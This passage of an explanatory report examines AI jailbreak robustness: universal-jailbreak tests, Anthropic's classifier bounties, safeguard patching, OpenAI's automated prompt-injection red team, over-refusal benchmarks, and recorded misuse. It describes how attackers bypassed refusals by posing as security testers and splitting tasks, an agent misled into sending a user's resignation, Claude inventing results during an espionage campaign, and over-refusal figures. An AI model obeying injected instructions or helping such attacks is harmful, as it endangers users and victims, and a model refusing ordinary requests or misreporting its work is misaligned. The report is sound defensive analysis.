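On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks unlocked at least one whole domain, even though the expert had not tailored them to that model. Random and expert attacks did well in nearly the same domains, so expertise mostly made attacks on the same weak points more effective. Grok and Gemini performed poorly outside biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

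A model's behaviour towards ordinary users was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. In chemistry and explosives, all the models refused almost every plainly worded request, even over ten tries, but attacks built largely from public material succeeded against Grok and Gemini.

Timm and colleagues attribute the better results to layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving for more than a year. That is plausible, and the companies' previous flagship models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. But the test did not switch layers on and off, so it cannot show which of them produced the better results.

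FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, used to work at Google DeepMind, one of the four companies tested. All four saw the findings before publication so that they could correct errors. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers, including those from OpenAI's own product. Human checkers agreed with its grades on 89 per cent of a sample of 600.

### What no successes in 1,000 trials can rule out

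Suppose that a fraction p of the random attacks would be universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 independent draws include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p were 1 per cent, this would be about 1 in 23,000, so the result practically rules that out. The usual convention is to rule out values of p for which the chance is below 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks are universal jailbreaks. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, and is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The measured rate was 18 in 1,000 for Gemini and 63 in 1,000 for Grok, so the gap between the stronger and weaker models is real.

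A limit of three in 1,000 still means that as many as 300,000 of the kit's 100 million combinations could be universal jailbreaks of Fable 5. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less likely, given how well the same attacks did elsewhere, but they don't yield a similar limit because the expert did not choose attacks at random. Neither set of failures is strong evidence about techniques outside the kit.

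The automated grader also missed 23.6 per cent of the answers that people judged to be successful jailbreaks. If it missed them at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 75 per cent of requests would score only about 58 per cent and would not count as universal. The true counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher. A count of zero could in principle have missed a few borderline cases, but it is unlikely to have missed many, because reviewers ultimately found no successful jailbreaks in a random check of 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an older model.

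The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, because the amounts change with the method of estimation while the ranking of the models stays the same. The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, many of which may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, stops after finding it, and checks about 100 answers to be sure it is reliable. By that method, a jailbreak for Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where the search succeeded, and one for Gemini costs $307 to $581. In the cyber domain alone, the cost for Grok is $24 by the first method and $206 by the second. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

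The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. It is the lowest average cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that is consistent with finding nothing, not the cost of an actual break. An attacker could still succeed for less. If the average were $14,200 and successes came at random, a person who spent a tenth of that would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of success. With ten such people, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could share the technique with the others.

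FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks, which its researchers expect to be particularly effective against the strongest models but to require far more resources. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in 2026 that automated querying can defeat classifiers that check one exchange at a time, but that the queries leave a trail monitoring may catch.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their first attackers

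Anthropic has tested its safeguards by paying people to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of one such system, which the company has since replaced. The system is named after its "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list might forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

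A language model without safety training uses the list to write many harmful and harmless requests, with answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. As the model writes each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new training material.

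In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that extracted answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six.

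One report did seem to succeed. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a programming error let the model generate up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) before stopping. The best of the other results came mainly from weaknesses in the automated grading. For example, some people produced very long answers that scored points but were not very useful.

However, the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more lenient version and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Claude's own training stopped only 14 per cent of these, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points,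 or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers required 23.7 per cent more computation.

People had not yet attacked this cheaper version, so Anthropic let the public attack a version with classifiers for a week in February 2025. According to the company's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. The system held for five days. Over the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

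The public faced different questions as well as more lenient classifiers, so the results don't establish that leniency made the classifiers easier to break. Participants also had some advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

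### The successor of 2026

Attackers later found further weaknesses in the first system. The most important was that its output classifier checked only the answer, which can look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which one classifier checks both together. This change increased the computation the safeguards needed by about half, so the developers added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, roughly one in ten. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harm in numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. A second probe works alongside the larger classifier.

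People who could win bounties attacked each version. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
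| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. Attackers found only one in the newest version, which could be luck. The developers also changed the questions and bounties between some rounds and did not always protect the same model.

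The gains in efficiency and convenience are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that version flagged 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, 100,000 harmless requests would produce 50 false positives, compared with 380 if the first system's measured increase is accurate. This also matters for safety, because developers are more likely to keep a safeguard switched on if it uses little computation and rarely flags harmless requests.

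Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in more than 1,700 hours, but that alone doesn't show that the new system is harder to break than the one in the 2025 public challenge. That challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At the same rate, attackers of the new system would have had a 63 per cent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in skill.

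How well the two-stage version held up depended on the attackers' skill. Bounty hunters found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme may therefore show how well a safeguard resists able amateurs and semi-professionals but overstate its strength against a specialist team.

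Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse model. When Cunningham's team tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under the other. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. A model this inaccurate might be of little use to an attacker who needs correct instructions for a weapon. But developers cannot count on jailbreaks reducing accuracy this much. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that others may do less damage, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

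Anthropic designed these systems, paid the people who attacked them, and decided how to grade the results. It also employed nearly all of the researchers behind the first system and all of those behind the second. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK institute tested other prototypes of the first system, and two of Sharma's co-authors were at Haize Labs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in good results, so its reports of its own failures, such as the one in the footnote, are more credible than its reports of success.

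### One vulnerability under three standards

Whether Anthropic's final system passed its test depends on the standard. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack beats it, so the system fails by their standard because one of 198,000 attempts exposed a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic reports that the system withstood all attempts at a universal jailbreak, because no attack got full answers to all eight questions. FAR.AI would probably have been stricter, since its threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75 per cent, equivalent to six of the eight questions, although it tests on 72 requests and grades them differently. Anthropic's researchers also use a broader definition in the same paper, describing a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of requests in a domain.

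The right standard depends on the harm. Someone who wants an AI agent to forward one confidential file needs to succeed only once, so the standard used by Nasr's group closely reflects the real danger of prompt injection. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions and cannot easily tell when one is wrong. A jailbreak that fails on a quarter of the questions may be useless to him.

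Human effort and automated search also give different estimates of what a jailbreak costs. In the later tests of Anthropic's first system, attackers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions with half the usual detail, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. At $100 an hour that is $2,700, far below the minimum of $14,200 that FAR.AI's search would need against newer models. For the version with a single classifier, the one such jailbreak took 100 hours, or $10,000. But these figures leave out the many attackers who found nothing, and counting their time could make the true cost many times higher.

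A developer would need much longer tests to show progress by this method. By the rule of three, attackers would have to work for about 11,000 hours without success before the developer could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that a universal jailbreak takes more than the 3,700 hours it took in 2025. The attackers would have to be at least as skilled as the earlier ones, and the developer could not change the system during the test.

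## What happens when developers patch

Anthropic did not patch its classifiers during its public challenge, but on a live service a developer can do so as soon as someone bypasses them. Experiments since 2024 suggest that patches work very well against attacks resembling those the developer has seen. They work less well against new kinds of attack, and a careless patch can undo an earlier one or block many harmless requests.

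### The patching cycle

Suppose the man who wants ransomware finds a disguise that gets his request past every safeguard. The developer must first learn of this. A reviewer may notice the conversation in stored traffic, a researcher may report the same technique, or the developer's own red team may already have found it. Someone then confirms that the answer was harmful, because a patch for a false alarm would only block more harmless requests.

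A classifier trained on a single jailbreak prompt may learn little more than its wording, which the attacker can change in a minute. The developer therefore has a language model write hundreds of variants that disguise other harmful requests in the same way. The training data also needs harmless requests in that disguise, or the classifier will learn to block any request that uses it.

The developer then retrains the classifier on this material. Retraining the main model instead would be slow and expensive. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recommend a separate detector because the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

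Before release, the developer checks how many unseen variants the new classifier blocks, whether it still stops older jailbreaks, and how many harmless requests it refuses. If the results are good enough, the developer deploys it. Staff then watch for the technique to return in another form and repeat the process if it does.

### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early controlled test of the cycle. The researchers applied six published jailbreak strategies to GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by an input classifier. The defender saw a few successful examples of each strategy, in some tests only one. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using them, including retraining the classifier, writing rules that match suspicious text, and adding a protective instruction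 to the user's prompt.

Retraining the classifier worked best. Training it on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of those strategies by 99.6 per cent, and of altered versions the defender had not seen by 93.6 per cent. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 if the attacker altered it. Text-matching rules also did well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect when the attack changed.

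Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1.3 per cent with all the variants. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less, as going from the weakest to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40 per cent.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though retraining did so only slightly. The test probably understates retraining's effect somewhat, because the researchers took harmless requests for both training and testing from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to it.

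The altered attacks were also easier to block than a determined person would be, because Peng and colleagues chose them in advance. A real attacker can study the patch and work around it. When Nasr's team later did this to three defences that relied on training against known attacks, it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.

The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even though its safeguards missed it at the time. This is reasonable up to a point, since a later review has more time and computing power. But an automated judge examined every answer in the experiment, while on a live service some successful jailbreaks may go unnoticed and so never lead to a patch.

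Even prompt detection may come too late. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to intervene before the misuse does much harm. It offers little protection when a single answer could cause serious damage.

### Detectors that age

A jailbreak detector misses more attacks over time if its developer doesn't update it. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

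They then retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no human labels after the first month. With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. It worked as well as retraining on human labels.

Training a detector on its own labels in this way works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If it labels an entirely new kind of attack as harmless, that error goes into its training data. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that replaces the harmful question in a suspicious prompt with other known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the monitor still missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed.

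Part of the data came from a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to simulate how each jailbreak spread, and assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The results therefore apply best to people who copy popular prompts, who are also the most likely to use a jailbreak the developer has already seen.

### A guardrail patched in production

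Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a largely automated patching cycle on a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cycle updates the company's guardrail, a small classifier that screens both requests and answers. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Three agents, which are programs built around language models, do most of the remaining work.

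The generation agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The validation agent returns faulty ones for repair and tests the current guardrail on the rest. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. The routing agent then trains a new guardrail and decides whether it is fit for release, using a score called F1:

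F1 = 100 × 2H / (2H + M + B)

Here H is the number of harmful requests the guardrail blocks, M the number it misses, and B the number of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it falls short, the system trains it further or generates new examples, and after two failures a person takes over.

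The table shows six of the threats in the order in which Sangfor patched them.

| Threat | F1 just before its patch | F1 just after | F1 after all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak using an unusual writing style | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
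| Jailbreak using role play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Jailbreak using unusual notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Only three of these are jailbreaks. The others are kinds of content the guardrail had not learned to block, and a developer elsewhere might not treat all of them as harmful. For each jailbreak, the researchers also reproduced a similar attack from a published paper, which the system had not used in training. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on these attacks, so the patches had taught it to recognise more than Sangfor's own examples.

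Some patches helped guardrails catch more harmful requests while wrongly blocking fewer harmless ones. For gambling, patching raised the share of harmful test requests caught from 43 to 99 per cent and cut the share of harmless ones wrongly blocked from 18 to 1.5 per cent. For role play, it cut the share of harmless requests blocked from two thirds to below 2 per cent. When a classifier has little information about an area, better examples can make it both stricter and more accurate.

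Patching also caused regressions. The gambling patch lowered the score on one of six general safety tests from 77.8 to 73.8, although later versions recovered most of the loss. The role-play patch included an extra round of training that raised the score on every threat patched so far but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on the one threat not yet patched. Only one of the two patches that used the extra training had this drop, so it may be chance, but it shows why developers should not judge a patch only by attacks they already know.

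Each patch took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the company's manual process. Timing starts when staff begin to confirm the threat, not when someone first exploits it. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language that its models handled poorly, and staff took over.

Sangfor sells the guardrail and employed several of the researchers. The researchers measured the patches on fixed test sets, so the scores do not show how well the guardrail would work against people who adapt their attacks to each new version. The guardrail also handles only single requests or single exchanges, not longer conversations. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation at the start because an attacker might otherwise corrupt the system's training with false examples.

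*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that adapted to most new attacks quickly, in a median of two training steps, without losing what it had already learned. But it begins to adapt only when it detects that a request looks unlike its training data. The two kinds of misinformation in the tests looked like ordinary text, so it never adapted to them, and it scored just 18.8 on the one about territorial sovereignty.

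A developer may be able to add some protection without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores known attacks in a library and compares each new prompt with them. When it started without a prepared library, its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 per cent after an average of 90 attack prompts. This could be a useful stopgap while the developer trains a better classifier, but when the system misses an attack, it adds that attack to the library only if its own check of the answer catches it.

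### Looking for attacks before outsiders find them

Developers can search for attacks themselves instead of waiting for attackers to find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team for Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can use this record to revise the instruction and try again several times. OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because they cannot see the agent's reasoning.

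According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that still worked, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and released the update to all Atlas users.

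OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made the browser. The value of finding new strategies is also uncertain, because it depends on whether criminals would soon have discovered them. If so, the patch prevented real attacks, but it may be that only a developer with this much computing power and inside access would have found them. Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw, is as hard to measure here as it was for ordinary software.

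OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An AI agent may encounter hostile instructions in any email, document or web page, and the company concedes that firm guarantees against them are hard to give. It says it aims to keep making attacks more difficult and expensive.

### Higher costs and forgotten patches

Many patches make attacks harder without removing the weakness. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that training a model against an attack that relied on very long prompts mostly just increased the prompt length the attacker needed. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this result, because better training makes their attack longer but never impossible.

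A newer version of a safeguard does not always take more effort to break. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers needed an average of 33 hours to find each high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's two-stage system, less than in the single classifier it replaced. The difference may mean little, since there were only five cases in one version and two in the other.

Patches can also interfere with one another. When a model trains on new examples, it may lose some of what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The developer may not notice if it tests only the latest attack. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) measures this loss as backward transfer. For each earlier attack, it takes the share the model blocks after all the patches, subtracts the share blocked immediately after that attack's own patch, and averages the differences. If a model blocked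 95 per cent of attempts at one attack after its patch but only 80 per cent after all the patches, that attack contributes −0.15 to the average.

Sood and colleagues try to preserve a model's protection against old attacks by mixing some of them into each new round of training. Before each round, their system calculates how much more likely the model is to give the safe answer to each stored attack than the unsafe one. It then retrains the model most often on the attacks with the smallest difference, where the old protection is weakest. They tested this on a small Llama model, training it on nine kinds of prompt injection in turn. Its backward transfer, which measures how later training changes performance on earlier attacks, was 0.119 better than the strongest rival's, or about 12 percentage points per earlier attack.

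Sangfor avoids the problem more simply by training each new guardrail from scratch on examples of every threat so far. In the table, no patched threat's score later fell by more than about a point and a half. A developer can retrain a small classifier this way in a few hours, but retraining a leading model from scratch for every jailbreak would be far too expensive.

Repeatedly patching the main model can also make it worse at other tasks. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 model lost much of its general knowledge after repeated rounds of safety training that changed all its parameters. Small add-on modules, which leave the original parameters unchanged, improved safety with little loss.

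### The cost of false positives

Suppose a company handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them. That is 100,000 false positives a day. Even at one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. In practice, most blocked users would have to reword their request or give up.

The mistakes may be spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If one million of the requests concern biology and all the mistakes occur there, the filter blocks one harmless biology question in ten, while people asking about other subjects notice nothing wrong. The effects of small patches can also add up. Ten patches that each raise the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points would double the daily total of mistakes to 200,000.

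A stricter setting can stop very few extra jailbreaks while blocking many more harmless requests. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks when its false positive rate was 0.1 per cent, and 0.2 per cent when the rate was 1 per cent. If a company receives 100 million harmless requests and 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day, the stricter setting would stop ten more jailbreaks and block 900,000 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the ten attackers want.

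Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company reasoned that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. To reduce the inconvenience, it passed blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

In August Anthropic released a better classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. It gave no comparable figure for harmful requests, but said the classifier would still generally catch them. Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional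 drug development. A patch can also increase false alarms, as when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier and it flagged more harmless coding requests.

Secrecy is another way to reduce false positives. Anthropic at first did not tell users when one set of Fable 5's safeguards had flagged a request. The company explained, in a statement quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. But Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off, apologised, and made the safeguards visible. Users who do not know a safeguard has affected their answer cannot object if it was a mistake, or look for help elsewhere.

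### Testing with pairs of requests

A developer can make any safeguard look effective by having it refuse more. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by pairing each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan to repeat a famous robbery today, and the harmless one is a request for the robbery's history. A model that responds based on topic alone will treat both the same way.

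For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives useful help. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A response's risk score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so two out of five gives a score of 40. A model's overall risk score is its average across all the harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. The table gives some results from Scale Labs' *Fortress* leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced all the models shown.

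| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

The trade-off is clearest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, and DeepSeek R1, which gave a great deal of harmful help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had nearly three times the risk score. The trade-off is not fixed, however, since Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both.

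The same comparison can show what a patch has done. If a model's risk score falls from 40 to 20 while its over-refusal score rises from 4 to 15, the developer may only have made it more cautious. If over-refusal stays at 4, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 5.8, according to Scale Labs, but we can't tell from that number alone whether the drop reflects better judgment or only more caution.

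The red-teamers wrote the harmless prompts to resemble harmful ones, so an over-refusal score of 21 does not mean that the model refuses a fifth of ordinary requests. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cyber operations, partly because an objective threshold for harm is hard to set there, so the test provides little evidence about the ransomware case. The prompts date from spring 2025 and were written against the models of that time. A developer that wants to check a new patch needs fresh pairs in which both requests use the disguise it is trying to block.

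## Recorded misuse of jailbroken systems

Evidence about how jailbroken systems are misused comes from forums where people share jailbreaks, files that attackers leave exposed, interviews, and developers' reports on accounts they have banned. Laboratory tests don't show who attacks commercial systems, and they usually end when the model gives the forbidden answer, so they don't show whether that answer helps anyone do harm.

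### Jailbreaks shared in public

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

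Five of the prompts succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five stayed online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked throughout. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten. The most effective ones still worked 48 per cent of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86 per cent. The update therefore gave good protection against people who copied old prompts, but much less against people who edited them.

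The collection shows which prompts were available to attackers, but not how they used them. Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on 13 kinds of question that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and the jailbreaks worked most often on questions about political lobbying and legal opinions. Many people who used these jailbreaks may have wanted nothing more dangerous than answers to such questions.

### An espionage campaign using Claude

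Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more serious case, a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers took login details and sensitive operational data.

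The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their system also divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long, and by then the attacks were under way. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them.

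Claude seems to have helped the group more by doing work than by providing knowledge. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, and a state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people to use them. But Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once. The number would be lower in practice because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its claims.

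This account depends on Anthropic's own records. The report names no victims and gives no technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would help outsiders check it. Anthropic also has conflicting interests. The case reflects badly on its safeguards, but it advertises what Claude can do, and the report goes on to recommend that security teams use AI.

### A criminal's exposed files

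Outsiders sometimes find misuse without a developer's help. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who worked alone and accidentally left his files exposed online, including records of his work with Google's Gemini. He had got Gemini to treat him as an authorised security tester, and it continued to do so in later sessions. Gemini then helped him even when he said plainly that he wanted to defraud people. Trend Micro partly blames weaker safeguards in languages other than English.

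The files indicate that he broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) adds that he used Gemini to control eight computers in a dental clinic and gain access to its database.

Trend Micro calls him low-skilled, so Gemini may have helped him more than Claude helped the espionage group. It set up servers, fixed his programs and generated likely variants of victims' passwords. But he bought stolen login data and used a commercial remote-access tool instead of writing his own malware. Trend Micro also credits the jailbroken model with helping his Telegram channel reach about 17,000 subscribers. He had run the channel since 2021 and began using AI on it only in September 2025, so Gemini cannot account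 for the whole audience. His planned cryptocurrency fraud ended before it made any meaningful money.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied AI chat logs and coding sessions that other hackers had accidentally exposed. In the logs, people of all skill levels easily bypassed safeguards, mostly on closed models rather than open-weight ones. The sample probably leaves out careful hackers, but no AI developer selected the cases, so it can include misuse that developers never noticed.

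### Boko Haram's training in jailbreaks

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described training sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the systems the group used. Both Boko Haram factions set up dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

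Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the interviewees said they had used jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. Having several accounts lets a group keep working when a developer bans one. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but the quotation doesn't indicate how many others held. It also quotes a former member who said they simply asked how to build a bomb and received a detailed answer. If he remembered correctly, refusal training failed without any jailbreak.

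Former members said that AI helped them coordinate attacks with smaller units and build bombs that were less dangerous to their own side. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Greater accuracy could plausibly help even a group that already knew how to make bombs. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* also mentions the internet and foreign and homegrown expertise, so some of the help may have come from those sources. Interviews can't establish whether a chatbot's answer was correct, or how an attack would have gone without it.

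AI Frontiers reports that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This evidence of intent makes the quality of the safeguards more important, but it does not show that the group could have made such weapons with a chatbot's help.

Many articles about the group's use of AI report the same 57 interviews, so the evidence can look broader than it is. Summaries can also make the evidence sound more certain than it is. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that AI "directly improved their operational capabilities". An AI system wrote that text from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

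### How developers find misuse and what they change

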